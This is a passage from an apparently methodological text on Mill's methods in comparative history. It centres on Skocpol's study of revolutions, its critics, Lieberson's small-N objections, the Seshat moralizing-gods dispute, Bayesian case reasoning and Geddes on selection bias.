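Jeffery Paige's *Agrarian Revolution* (1975), as Skocpol and Somers describe it, comes close to the deductive approach. Paige first theorized which rural class relations should lead to which kinds of conflict, then tested the theory statistically on 135 agricultural export sectors in 70 countries, and finally applied it to the histories of Peru, Angola and Vietnam. Skocpol's own study of revolutions, by contrast, relied on Mill's methods of agreement and difference.

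## Skocpol's comparison of revolutions and the dispute over what it shows

In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Theda Skocpol tried to explain why France, Russia and China had social revolutions while other countries went through similar crises without one. The book became the best-known use of Mill's methods in social science. Critics soon argued that the methods didn't support her conclusions, though at least one still found the conclusions convincing.

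Skocpol defined a social revolution as a rapid, basic change in both a society's state and its class structure, carried out partly by revolts from below. This definition excludes coups, as well as political revolutions that leave the class structure unchanged. Her three cases were the revolutions that began in France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China in 1911. The Chinese revolution ended only with the Communist victory of 1949.

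### The argument and its contrast cases

Skocpol had set out much of the argument in an earlier article, *France, Russia, China* (1976). Before their revolutions, all three countries were what she called agrarian bureaucracies, in which a partly bureaucratic state and a landed upper class jointly controlled the peasants. The state needed landowners to keep order in the countryside, and the landowners needed the state's soldiers to make peasants pay their rents.

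Competition with more modern countries strained this arrangement. Governments needed better armies and therefore more taxes. They could take only so much from the peasants, so reform usually meant taking from the landowners, who could block it if they had enough influence inside the state. A government caught between foreign competition and its landowners might lose control of its administration and army. Peasants could then attack their landlords if their villages could organise without the landlords' permission.

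Skocpol thought that peasants in every agrarian bureaucracy had enough grievances to rebel, in quiet times as well as revolutionary ones. On her account, then, peasant grievances cannot explain why only some of these countries had revolutions.

She then used crises that had ended differently to test separate parts of her argument, as Skocpol and Somers explain. She used Japan's Meiji Restoration of 1868–73 and Prussia's reforms of 1807–14 to test the part about the state. Both governments faced severe foreign pressure, but their landowners had little hold on the state, so officials could push reforms through. She used England's revolutions of 1640–88 and Germany's failed revolution of 1848–50 to test the part about the peasants. Capitalist farming had broken up England's village communities, and in Germany the Junkers, a class of large landlords, kept their peasants under control. Skocpol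 also discussed Russia's failed revolution of 1905.

### The cases side by side

Goertz and Mahoney (2004), in *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*, turned Skocpol's descriptions into scores, where 0 means a condition was absent and 1 means it was fully present. They added two conditions from her book to the three already described: agrarian backwardness, which made it harder for a country to respond to a crisis, and landlords' vulnerability to attack.

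| Case | Foreign pressure | Landowners' leverage in the state | Agrarian backwardness | Peasant autonomy | Landlord vulnerability | Social revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | yes |
| Russia 1917 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| China | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | yes |
| England | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |
| Russia 1905 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no |
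| Germany 1848 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | no |
| Prussia 1807–14 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | no |
| Japan | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |

Goertz and Mahoney's yes-or-no tests count a condition as present if it scores above 0.5. With that cut-off, the method of agreement rules out all three of Skocpol's main conditions, because France faced only moderate foreign pressure, Russian landowners had little leverage, and Chinese peasants had no autonomy. It also rules out agrarian backwardness, because Russia scores only 0.5. Only landlord vulnerability is present in all three revolutions, and Russia in 1905 shows that it was not enough to cause one.

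France's score for foreign pressure is on the cut-off, so a slightly different reading of French history would let that condition pass. The scores for Russian landowners and Chinese peasants are far from it. Skocpol herself wrote in 1976 that only two of the three old regimes were inherently unable to raise more resources. The exception was Russia, whose government had been industrialising with some success until the First World War overwhelmed it.

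The closest thing to a matched pair is Russia in 1905 and Russia in 1917, which have identical scores except for foreign pressure. The comparison supports Skocpol's argument that the old regime survived in 1905 because the pressure suddenly ended. But the table leaves out much that changed in those twelve years. The government had begun to reform agriculture and to let peasants move permanently to the towns, and by 1917 it had conscripted huge numbers of peasants.

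No other pair of cases comes close to matching on every factor but one, as the method of difference requires. France and England have the same score for foreign pressure but very different scores for backwardness, peasant autonomy and landlord vulnerability, and their revolutions were more than a century apart. Sekhon therefore rejects Skocpol's claim to have used the method of difference. At best, he argues, she used the method of agreement twice, which is Mill's joint method. Her comparison doesn't meet the requirements of the joint method either, because the contrast cases must have nothing in common except the absence of the cause, and Skocpol chose hers because they resembled the revolutions in many ways.

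### Burawoy's objection and the two-level reply

The sociologist Michael Burawoy argued in 1989 that Mill's principles, applied strictly, would refute the theory. England in 1640 and Germany in 1848 had real political revolutions, but military defeat provoked neither. If political crises can begin without foreign pressure, it is not necessary for them. The scores support Burawoy, because England and Germany are at or below 0.5.

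Goertz and Mahoney reply that Burawoy misread the structure of the theory. On their reading, Skocpol claimed that only state breakdown and peasant revolt were necessary for a social revolution, and that together they were sufficient. The five conditions in the table are alternative ways of producing these two. Foreign pressure, landowners' leverage or backwardness can each break down a state, and either peasant autonomy or landlord vulnerability can produce a revolt. A country that lacks one of the five therefore doesn't contradict the theory, as long as it has another that produces the same result.

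Each score for breakdown or revolt in the next table is the highest score among the conditions that could produce it. The last two columns score the outcome in two ways from the three parts of Skocpol's definition, which are revolt from below, change in the state and change in the class structure.

| Case | State breakdown | Peasant revolt | Social revolution (lowest of three parts) | Social revolution (average of three parts) |
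|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Russia 1917 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| England | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Russia 1905 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Germany 1848 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Prussia 1807–14 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Japan | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

With the same cut-off as before, the theory fits every case. England, Prussia and Japan had a breakdown without a peasant revolt, and no social revolution followed. Russia in 1905 had a revolt without a breakdown, Germany had neither, and the three countries with both had revolutions. Two conditions can combine in four ways, and the eight cases cover all four, which is more than the shopkeepers had.

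Goertz and Mahoney defend Skocpol's theory against Burawoy, but they give up what she had used Japan and Prussia to show, which is that a state under heavy foreign pressure could avoid breakdown if its landowners were weak. In their version, pressure alone is enough to break a state, and Japan counts as a case of breakdown only because the foreign pressure on it was high.

The finding that social revolutions require peasant revolts also depends partly on how the outcome is defined. If an event must include a revolt from below to count as a social revolution, the finding is close to true by definition in a country of peasants. England and Japan changed their states thoroughly without any peasant revolt, so when the three parts of the outcome are averaged, they score 0.42 on the outcome and 0 on a supposedly necessary condition.

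The theory passed the tests for both necessity and sufficiency only when Goertz and Mahoney used yes-or-no scores. They also ran the tests on the full scores, allowing a margin of 0.25 for error. When they gave the outcome the score of its lowest-scoring part, peasant revolt and state breakdown both passed as necessary, but Prussia and Russia in 1905 counted against the claim that the two together are sufficient. When they used the average of the parts, the two together passed as sufficient, but England and Japan counted against the claim that peasant revolt is necessary.

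Readers also disagree about how to fill in the table. In *Miejsce metody porównawczej w teorii rewolucji Thedy Skocpol*, the philosopher Krzysztof Brzechczyn (2016) summarises the same book and records peasant revolts in both Prussia and Japan. If he is right, and if those states broke down as Goertz and Mahoney's scores imply, then both countries had the full combination of conditions but no social revolution. Mahoney and Terrie observe that changing the value of one or two variables is often enough to overturn a theory in this kind of research, so they want researchers to remove all measurement error from each case. But the disagreement here is about what counts as a revolt, and more facts about Japan might not settle it.

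### Nichols on where the conditions came from

Elizabeth Nichols objected in 1986 that Skocpol could not have identified her two main causes, state crisis and peasant revolt, by comparison alone. As Brzechczyn reports, Nichols pointed out that the three revolutions had other things in common, so Skocpol must have had some other reason to prefer these two, but her book contained no explicit theory to justify the choice. Nichols also questioned whether the three revolutions belonged together, since historians usually call the French Revolution bourgeois and the Russian and Chinese revolutions proletarian.

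Skocpol's earlier article, from 1976, supports the point about shared features. In it she described each revolution as a combination of three developments, the third of which was a political movement led by people on the margins of the elite. All three countries had such a movement, so the method of agreement cannot eliminate it as a cause. She gave it a lesser role because she thought its leaders could achieve little until the state had broken down and the peasants were in revolt. She may well be right, but this is a judgement about how revolutions work, and she could not have derived it from a table of shared features.

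In her reply, also from 1986, Skocpol said the book had the merit of not taking its causal arguments from an existing theory. She had gone back and forth between history and hypotheses. Unexpected parallels between France and China gave her a rough idea, which she sharpened and then applied to Russia and the contrast cases. She also accepted, as she had in the book, that comparison cannot determine which cases to study or supply the hypotheses.

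This account makes some of her evidence weaker than it looks. France and China inspired the idea, so it is no surprise that they fit it. Russia was the first revolution that could test the idea, which failed in one respect because Russian landowners had little leverage over the state. Skocpol instead attributed the Russian collapse to the extreme pressure of the war. That explanation is reasonable, but Russia no longer tests the theory once the theory has been adjusted to fit it.

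### Does the evidence lie in the narratives?

William Sewell (1990), in *Three Temporalities*, found Skocpol's explanation powerful and largely convincing but thought her comparisons did not prove it. He argued that to show that a social revolution needs autonomous peasants, she needed a country where military failure and strong landowners caused a political revolution that went no further because the peasants could not organise. She had no such case. Japan and Prussia had only the military failure, England had only the strong landowners, and Germany in 1848 had none of the three conditions.

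China is the only country in the first table with high foreign pressure, high leverage and no peasant autonomy, yet it had a social revolution. Skocpol answered that the Chinese revolution stalled because the peasants lacked autonomy, and succeeded only after the Communists had organised them in the 1940s. Sewell thought peasant autonomy may have been a result of local revolution rather than a precondition for it, because the Communists organised the villages in districts they already controlled.

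Sewell also objected to treating the revolutions as repeated runs of one experiment. Russia in 1917 had an industrial working class, which France in 1789 did not, and the Bolsheviks had studied the French Revolution for lessons. Skocpol ruled out a workers' revolt as a necessary cause in Russia because France and China had revolutions without one. But if the conditions for revolution changed between 1789 and 1917, a workers' revolt could have been necessary in Russia alone.

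The narrative is what persuaded Sewell. Most of Skocpol's book consists of detailed accounts of how separate processes, such as a war, a tax dispute and a rural uprising, combined to produce a revolution. *Skocpol on the Chinese Revolution* (2014) counts 54 pages on China alone. These accounts are within-case evidence. For Russia, a reader can follow the steps from mobilisation through years of heavy losses to the collapse of the army. But the Chinese case shows that narratives can be ambiguous too, and a convincing one is easier to write when the author already knows the outcome.

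Jack Goldstone, another sociologist of revolutions, goes further than Sewell and denies that Skocpol's method is Millian at all. His view fits her narratives. It also fits her main conclusion, since Mill's rules cannot produce a theory in which one condition can substitute for another. But she applied the method of agreement in its purest form in one of her least convincing steps, when she dismissed the Russian workers as a cause because other revolutions had lacked them.

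In 1999 James Mahoney proposed that Skocpol had combined three kinds of comparison. In *nominal* comparison, a condition is either present or absent, as in Mill's methods of agreement and difference. In *ordinal* comparison, the researcher ranks cases by how much of a condition they have, which is closer to concomitant variation. In *narrative* comparison, the researcher checks whether a similar sequence of events links the causes to the outcome in each country.

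The ordinal reading accounts for Japan and Prussia better than the two-level version does. No single condition ranks the cases correctly, since Japan was under more foreign pressure than France, and English landowners had more leverage than French ones. But if we add up the scores for the three conditions for state breakdown in the first table, China scores 2.5, France 2.25, and England and 1917 Russia 1.75 each. The other four cases score 1.25 or less. The total separates the governments that collapsed from those that reformed or held on, which is the distinction Skocpol used the contrast cases to draw.

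This pattern is suggestive at most, because giving the three conditions equal weight is arbitrary and the scores come from a book whose author already had this explanation in mind. The pattern also makes the design harder to defend by appeal to Mill, because if the causes of state breakdown add together, his objection about national wealth applies to breakdown too.

### Iran

The Iranian revolution of 1977–79 began just as Skocpol was finishing the book. She applied her framework to it in an article in *Theory and Society* (Skocpol 1982). Anyone who had used France, Russia and China as precedents would have expected the Shah to survive. He had not lost a war, his army was large and well equipped, and no landowning class could block his reforms. The revolt came from the cities, and peasants played little part in it.

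Skocpol conceded that Iran did not fit her theory. In the book she had insisted that revolutions are not made but come about, because nobody had planned the collapse of the old regimes. In Iran, a mass movement deliberately overthrew the government while the army was still intact.

Skocpol's explanation of the Iranian revolution kept the general structure of her theory but changed the specific causes. Iran's government lived on oil revenue and needed little support from any social class, so it had no allies when the protests began. Merchants in the bazaars and clergy in the mosques had networks outside the state's control, which helped urban crowds organize as village communities had helped French and Russian peasants. Shi'a Islam, with its stories of martyrdom, helped people keep marching after soldiers had fired on them. In her 1979 book, Skocpol had given ideas a much smaller role.

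"Peasant autonomy" thus became one example of a broader condition, a community's ability to organise against the state. The broader condition may be the real cause, but that claim is harder to refute, because after almost any successful revolt a researcher can find some network that the rebels used.

Another defence is that Iran lay outside the theory's scope. Skocpol had limited her claims to agrarian bureaucracies without a significant colonial past, and Iran in the 1970s was an oil state with large cities. Mahoney and Terrie think such limits are legitimate, because a theory built to explain a few cases in detail is likely to omit causes that matter in others. With this limit, Iran is not evidence against her account of France, Russia and China, but those three revolutions also gave no guidance about Iran. Nobody could have known from the comparison alone that oil revenue and urban networks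 were the differences that would matter.

### Later comparisons

Quinn writes in *Evolving Debate*, a study guide to Skocpol's book, that events did more than argument to move the debate on. The revolutions in Iran and Nicaragua, and those that followed the end of colonial rule, led scholars to look beyond the classic cases. Barbara Geddes used Latin American countries to test the link between foreign threat and revolution, and Timothy Wickham-Crowley used Boolean algebra to look for combinations of causes.

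John Foran's comparison, which Brzechczyn describes, covered Mexico, Cuba, Nicaragua, Iran and China. Foran attributed the successful revolutions to five conditions acting together:

- economic development that depended on foreign countries
- a repressive state
- a culture of political opposition
- an economic crisis
- an opening in the international situation

Foran then examined twenty failed revolutions and concluded that each had lacked at least one of the five conditions. Twenty contrast cases are a large improvement on Skocpol's handful, and Foran consistently treated every condition as either present or absent. Still, a researcher may find a condition such as "a culture of political opposition" more easily in a country where the opposition won.

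Foran's list of causes has almost nothing in common with Skocpol's, although both scholars included China. It has culture and economic crisis in place of landowners and peasant villages. The lists differ partly because the two scholars compared China with different countries. Beck (2018), in *The Structure of Comparison in the Study of Revolution*, argues that throughout the field, scholars' choices of which revolutions to compare have shaped the theories they can develop, and that these choices led to a long stalemate over whether revolutions follow universal patterns.

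Many historical sociologists now doubt the premises of Skocpol's design. Nicholas Hoover Wilson and Damon Mayrl's volume *After Positivism* (2024) starts from the view that cases are seldom independent, that comparison does not reliably establish causes, and that the usual methods deal poorly with meaning and sequence. Sewell made much the same complaints in 1990. The contributors still keep comparison, partly because researchers find it useful, but look for other ways to justify it. One comes from Sewell, who suspected that comparison had helped Skocpol most before she tested anything, when her knowledge of China led her to notice things in French history that she might otherwise have missed.

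## What a handful of cases cannot show

Skocpol's critics argued about whether her countries supported her conclusions. The sociologist Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, made an objection that applies to any study using Mill's methods on a few cases. The researcher has to assume that causes are deterministic, that the records contain no errors, that the outcome has only one cause and that causes do not interact. Lieberson thought these assumptions were wrong for most social processes, and he wanted researchers to justify them much more rigorously before using the methods on small samples.

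### The drunk drivers

Lieberson's best-known example compares two drunk drivers who each run a red light. The first collides with a crossing car, while the second finds the road clear and gets through safely. Lieberson argued that by the method of difference, the crossing car would count as the cause of the accident, and drunkenness and running the light would not, since both drivers were drunk and ran the light but only one crashed.

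Drivers 1 and 2 in the table come from Lieberson. The other two drivers and the last two conditions were added to show that a small change can alter the answer.

| Driver | Drunk | Ran a red light | Car crossing | Icy road | Radio on | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

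Driver 3 was sober and waited at the light while a car crossed. Driver 3 had no accident, so the reasoning that ruled out the drink and the red light also rules out the crossing car. With the ice and the radio set aside, no possible cause is left. The reasoning fails because running a light and meeting a crossing car are dangerous only in combination.

Driver 4 skidded on ice at an empty junction and hit a lamp post, so the two accidents had different causes. The method of agreement now rules out drink, the red light, the crossing car and the ice, because none of them was present in both accidents. That leaves only the radio, which was on in both cars that crashed and off in both that didn't. The same pattern made the supermarket look like the cause in the bypass example.

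An error in the records can cause a similar mistake. Suppose a witness wrongly reports that Driver 1 had a green light. If nobody has recorded the radios, Drivers 1 and 3 will appear to differ only in drink, so we would blame drink alone.

Drink may also be a probabilistic cause of accidents rather than a deterministic one, in which case Driver 2's safe journey is only weak evidence that drink is harmless. Sekhon shows that the same distinction matters for judging Skocpol's argument. Barbara Geddes's figures count against a deterministic link between foreign threat and revolution, but they support the claim that foreign threat makes revolution more likely.

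### Coincidences and coding errors

A short calculation with made-up numbers gives a sense of how serious these problems are. Suppose a researcher lists 21 conditions. One is the true cause, which is present whenever the outcome occurs and absent whenever it doesn't. The other 20 have nothing to do with the outcome, and each is present in half of all cases, independently of the others.

If a researcher checks 20 irrelevant conditions, each with an independent 1 in 2 chance of being present in any case, each condition has a 1 in 8 chance of being present in all three cases with the outcome. An average of 20/2³ = 2.5 irrelevant conditions therefore pass the method of agreement by coincidence. If the researcher adds three cases without the outcome and requires the condition to be absent from all of them, the average falls to 20/2⁶, or about 0.3.

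Suppose the researcher codes each condition wrongly one time in ten. A single mistake in coding the true cause eliminates it, so its chance of surviving six cases is only 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

| Cases with the outcome | Cases without it | Irrelevant conditions that survive, on average | Chance that the true cause survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 73% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 53% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.005 | 28% |

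Adding cases rules out more coincidences, but under strict elimination it also gives the researcher more chances to discard the true cause. With six cases, the true cause is the only survivor about 39% of the time. If the researcher instead keeps any condition that fits at least five of the six cases, the true cause survives 89% of the time, but about two irrelevant conditions also survive.

The calculation understates the difficulty in one way, because it assumes that conditions are independent, and real ones rarely are. Countries with big armies also tend to have tax offices, roads and foreign enemies. If a condition always accompanies the true cause, comparing more cases will never rule it out.

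The statistically minded political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba drew a similar lesson in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), a widely read guide to research whose rules Munck (1998) summarises in *Canons of Research Design in Qualitative Analysis*. They warned against trying to draw more inferences than the observations can support. They recommended adding cases or making more observations at another level, for instance by studying a country's provinces. They also wanted researchers to estimate and report their measurement error, which researchers who compare only a few cases seldom do.

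### Moralizing gods and missing records

Coding errors are worse when they all bias the result in the same direction. A dispute about religion shows that one coding decision can reverse a conclusion, even in a large study.

Some scholars think that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped strangers cooperate, and so allowed societies to grow. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues tested the idea in *Nature* using Seshat, a database of historical societies. They reported that moralizing gods usually appeared after a society had become large and complex, in which case belief in them could not have caused the growth. Their data covered 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years, but the main comparison of growth before and after these gods appeared used only 12 regions.

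Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that the database had no information about moralizing gods for 61% of the data points, most of them from smaller societies. The original analysis had treated these unknowns as absences. When Beheim's team used only the known values, or filled the gaps by standard statistical methods, the gods came first instead. *Nature* published the critique in 2021. Whitehouse's team retracted its original paper and later published a corrected and extended analysis, which again found that moralizing gods had not driven the growth of complex societies.

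Coding missing evidence as absence could produce this result. Suppose people in some region believed in a moralizing god by the year 500, their society grew between 600 and 900, and the earliest surviving text to mention the god dates from 1000. A researcher who codes the belief as absent before 1000 will conclude that it began after the society grew. Leaving out the unknown years also skews the comparison, because it gives more weight to societies that left good records.

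Beheim's team could find the problem because the data and the analysis were public. In a book about three revolutions, the author makes the same kind of decision while telling the story. As we saw, scholars disagree about whether Japan and Prussia had peasant revolts. A reader who sees only a "no" in a table can't tell whether historians looked for revolts and found none, or never looked.

### What the defenders say

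Jukka Savolainen defended Mill's methods in 1994 as a rational way to draw conclusions from small samples. Mackie's analysis supports part of that defence. The comparison of Drivers 1 and 2 shows only that the crossing car was part of some combination sufficient to cause an accident. This is true, and it doesn't rule out the drink or the red light as causes. A researcher who accepts this limited conclusion can drop two of Lieberson's four assumptions, that there is only one cause and that causes do not interact. But the researcher still needs deterministic causes, correct records and two cases that match in every other relevant respect. Lieberson replied in the same year that the methods still couldn't deal with probabilistic causes, interactions or several causes at once.

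Mahoney and Terrie object that Lieberson and other critics judge comparative historians by the standards of statistics. Historians do want to explain particular cases rather than estimate average effects, but that aim is more demanding in some respects. As Mahoney and Terrie acknowledge, leaving out one important cause is a serious failure if the goal is to explain a particular case as completely as possible.

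Mill's methods use what happened in one case to rule out an explanation of another, so the cause has to work the same way in both. Kuehn and Rohlfing (2010), in *Causal Explanation and Multi-Method Research in the Social Sciences*, accordingly call an explanation deterministic only if the cause has the same effect in every case it is meant to cover, and a causal process connects cause and effect each time. Some defenders also say that determinism is harmless when the question is about a single case. Mahoney argued in 2008 that once an event has happened or not, its probability is 1 or 0. But that certainty doesn't extend to other cases, just as knowing that a coin landed heads doesn't help anyone predict or explain the next toss.

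The most persuasive reply is that comparison was never supposed to establish causes by itself. *Strategies of Causal Inference in Small-N Analysis* (Mahoney 2000) points out that scholars disagree about which procedures comparative historians use. Tulia Falleti and Mahoney wrote in 2015 that Mill's methods are weak on their own, and that researchers normally have to combine them with evidence from within each case.

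Mahoney (2012) explains how to judge the strength of such evidence. Some evidence must exist if an explanation is true. If drink caused Driver 1's accident, a blood test should find alcohol. A negative test rules out drink, but a positive one proves little, because Driver 2 would also test positive. Other evidence would be hard to explain if drink were not the cause, such as a video of the driver slumped over the wheel as the light turns red. Such a video would nearly prove that drink caused the accident, but its absence would not rule drink out, since most junctions have no camera.

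Within-case evidence also has limits. Kuehn and Rohlfing argue that it is hard to generalize from if causes are probabilistic. If a process links the cause to the outcome in seven cases out of ten, a researcher who traces three cases has about a one in three chance of finding the process in all three, and might easily conclude that it is universal. *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* argues that a causal claim needs evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. If so, tracing cannot fully replace comparison. Even the video persuades us partly because we already know from many other people how alcohol affects driving.

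### Order and pace

Tables of conditions also leave out the order in which things happened, a weakness that Lieberson's list doesn't cover. In the 1980s and 1990s, the governments of Argentina and Colombia were both shifting power to local authorities, though Argentina had started earlier. Both countries transferred responsibilities, money and political authority, so a yes-or-no table would treat them as identical. Falleti found that the order of these transfers affected how much power local politicians gained. They gained a lot in Colombia, which began with political authority, for instance by letting towns elect their mayors, and much less in Argentina, which began by handing over responsibilities such as schools.

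Sewell's study of the storming of the Bastille shows why the order of events can matter so much. The National Assembly at first saw the news of the attack as disastrous. The king then withdrew his troops, which strengthened the Assembly, and its members began to describe the violence as a legitimate rising of the people. If the king had withdrawn the troops before the attack, the members would have had little reason to see it that way.

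Pace can also matter. Conscripting a million peasants in three years may provoke a revolt that conscripting them over thirty years would not, but both count as a "yes" for conscription. A researcher who already suspects that order or speed matters can add it to the table as a condition. That suspicion usually comes from studying at least one case closely, which is a reason to trace a process before choosing cases to compare.

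### Two billionaires

Seawright, in *Beyond Mill*, asks what would have to be true for a comparison of two cases to reveal a causal effect. He starts from a definition of causation that is standard in statistics. The effect of a tariff on a country is the difference between its wealth with the tariff and the wealth that the *same* country would have had without it:

effect in country 1 = Y₁(tariff) − Y₁(no tariff)

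Nobody can observe the last term, so the researcher substitutes the wealth of a second country that had no tariff, Y₂(no tariff). The answer is correct only if the two countries would have been equally wealthy without tariffs.

Random assignment can balance such differences across thousands of people, but with only one country in each group there is nothing to average, so the differences could add up as easily as cancel out. The researcher might argue instead that the other differences have tiny effects, but Seawright replies that this will convince only readers who already believe the tariff is the main cause.

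His own example compares two conservative American billionaires. David Koch made much of his politics public, while John Menard Jr. kept quiet. Menard owned a chain of home improvement stores under his own name, which customers could boycott. Koch's companies sold mostly to other companies, so speaking out was less risky for him. This explanation is plausible, and the two men had much in common, including friends and opinions. But Koch came from a rich family and lived in Manhattan, where he gave large sums to the arts and medical research, while Menard grew up in the middle class and stayed in Wisconsin. No one knows how much these differences affect a billionaire's willingness to speak in public, or even in which direction. Two countries are unlikely to match closely enough to isolate a cause if two men this similar don't.

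Seawright still thinks that researchers should compare cases. Comparison can sharpen a concept, such as the difference between open and hidden political influence. It can show how widely a cause established in one place operates elsewhere. It can suggest why a cause has a large effect in one setting and a small one in another, though researchers would then have to test those explanations another way.

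### Letting each case shift the odds

Lieberson eventually proposed an alternative with Horwich, modeled on the early research on smoking and lung cancer, in which scientists could not run experiments on people. The researcher derives many implications from a theory and judges how well the evidence fits them as a whole, so one failed implication need not refute the theory. If smoking causes cancer, for example, heavy smokers should get it more often than light smokers, and people who quit should get it less often than those who continue.

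Bayesian methods do something similar with numbers. The researcher starts with the odds between two rival hypotheses and estimates how probable each piece of evidence would be under each one. The researcher then multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, called the *likelihood ratio*, to get the new odds. The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman have applied this reasoning to historical case studies. Their approach doesn't require matched cases, since any case is useful if its history is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, also political scientists, use Bayesian models to combine cross-case patterns with clues from inside individual cases.

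The bypass towns illustrate this with invented probabilities. If supermarkets harm shops, a town with a supermarket has an 80% chance of losing most of its shops, and a town without one has a 20% chance. If supermarkets make no difference, every town has a 50% chance. The shopkeepers initially consider these two hypotheses equally likely. The last two rows add a new town and a discovery in Town A's records.

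| Evidence | Probability if supermarkets harm shops | Probability if they make no difference | Likelihood ratio | Odds that they harm shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A: supermarket, shops closed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Town B: supermarket, shops closed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Town C: no supermarket, shops survived | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 to 1 |
| Town D: no supermarket, shops survived | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 6.6 to 1 |
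| New town: supermarket, shops survived | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Town A's grocers lost trade in the month the supermarket opened | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 16 to 1 |

The new town lowers the probability that supermarkets do harm from 87% to 72%, but it doesn't refute the first hypothesis. The grocers' accounts are almost as strong evidence as the four original towns combined, so within-case evidence can make up for a shortage of cases. But this depends on the judgement that such a sudden loss of trade would be unlikely otherwise. If its probability were 0.4 instead of 0.1, perhaps because a recession began in the same month, the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5. A researcher who already knows the outcome may find it hard to choose these probabilities fairly.

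The calculation also can't separate hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Suppose the shopkeepers add a third hypothesis, that supermarkets harm shops only in small towns and a larger town has a 20% chance of losing its shops with or without a supermarket. They give all three hypotheses the same probability to begin with. Town E is larger and has a supermarket, so its chance of losing its shops is 80%, 50% or 20%, depending on which hypothesis is true, and the average is 50%.

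Evidence from the four original towns lowers the probability that supermarkets make no difference to 7%. The other two hypotheses rise to about 46% each, because everything that happened in those towns was equally likely under both. The forecast for Town E is still 50%. The shopkeepers have learned that supermarkets probably harm shops in some towns, but they need evidence from a larger town with a supermarket, or evidence of why the shops in Towns A and B lost their customers, to learn whether one will harm their own shops.

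## How the choice of cases changes the answer

The shopkeepers in the bypass example could look for more evidence by writing to every town in their region where most of the shops have closed. Suppose they find ten such towns, nine of which have a supermarket on the outskirts. They can now fill in the left-hand column of this table but not the right.

| | Most shops closed | Most shops survived |
|---|---|---|
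| Supermarket | 9 | ? |
| No supermarket | 1 | ? |

To work out how often shops close after a supermarket opens, the shopkeepers have to divide 9 by the number of all towns with supermarkets, including those that kept their shops. Suppose 81 of the towns that kept their shops have a supermarket and 9 don't. Then shops closed in 9 of the 90 towns with a supermarket and in 1 of the 10 without. The rate is 10% either way, so supermarkets seem to make no difference. If instead 9 of the towns that kept their shops have a supermarket and 81 don't, shops closed in 9 of 18 towns with one and in 1 of 82 without, or 50% against about 1%. The ten towns the shopkeepers wrote to would look the same in both situations.

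Researchers who choose cases because the outcome occurred in them are *selecting on the outcome*. From such cases they can estimate P(condition | outcome), which is 90% here, but not P(outcome | condition), which a forecaster needs. Some studies of precedents for AI have similarly started from technologies that people already suspected of showing the outcome.

Studying only cases where the outcome had occurred was standard in comparative politics when Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested a conclusion reached that way. Many scholars had studied five fast-growing economies: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers, so these scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy to grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (illegal or state-run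 unions, no strikes, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Differences in repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

Choosing cases by region can have the same effect. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation. But East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so a specialist in the region mostly picks fast-growing countries without meaning to.

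### Foreign threat and revolution in Latin America

Geddes also tested Skocpol's claim that foreign pressure contributed to almost every revolutionary crisis. Skocpol had used contrast cases to test her claims about landowners and peasants, but Geddes pointed out that none of them tested the claim about foreign pressure. Testing it would require comparing countries that all had the other conditions for revolution, some under foreign threat and some not.

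Geddes thought that nine Latin American countries came close: Bolivia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, Nicaragua, Paraguay and Peru. In each, the upper class had its own wealth in land or mines and a share of political power, and many peasants lived in villages that ran their own affairs. Scholars disagree about how free those villages were. Geddes's best evidence for their freedom was that several of these countries had revolutions, which is slightly circular because village freedom was supposed to be a condition for revolution.

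She also needed a definition of threat. Late eighteenth-century France was a poor standard, since it was arguably the most powerful country in the world and its neighbours had more to fear than it did. Geddes used a stricter definition, counting a country as threatened only if it lost a war and the enemy also invaded it or took territory. A revolution had to follow within 20 years to count in Skocpol's favour.

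| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a war and was also invaded or lost land | Bolivia in 1952, 17 years after its defeat | Bolivia (1839, 1883 and 1903), Peru (1839 and 1883), Mexico (1848), Paraguay (1869) |
| No such defeat in the previous 20 years | Mexico 1910, Nicaragua 1979 | All other periods |

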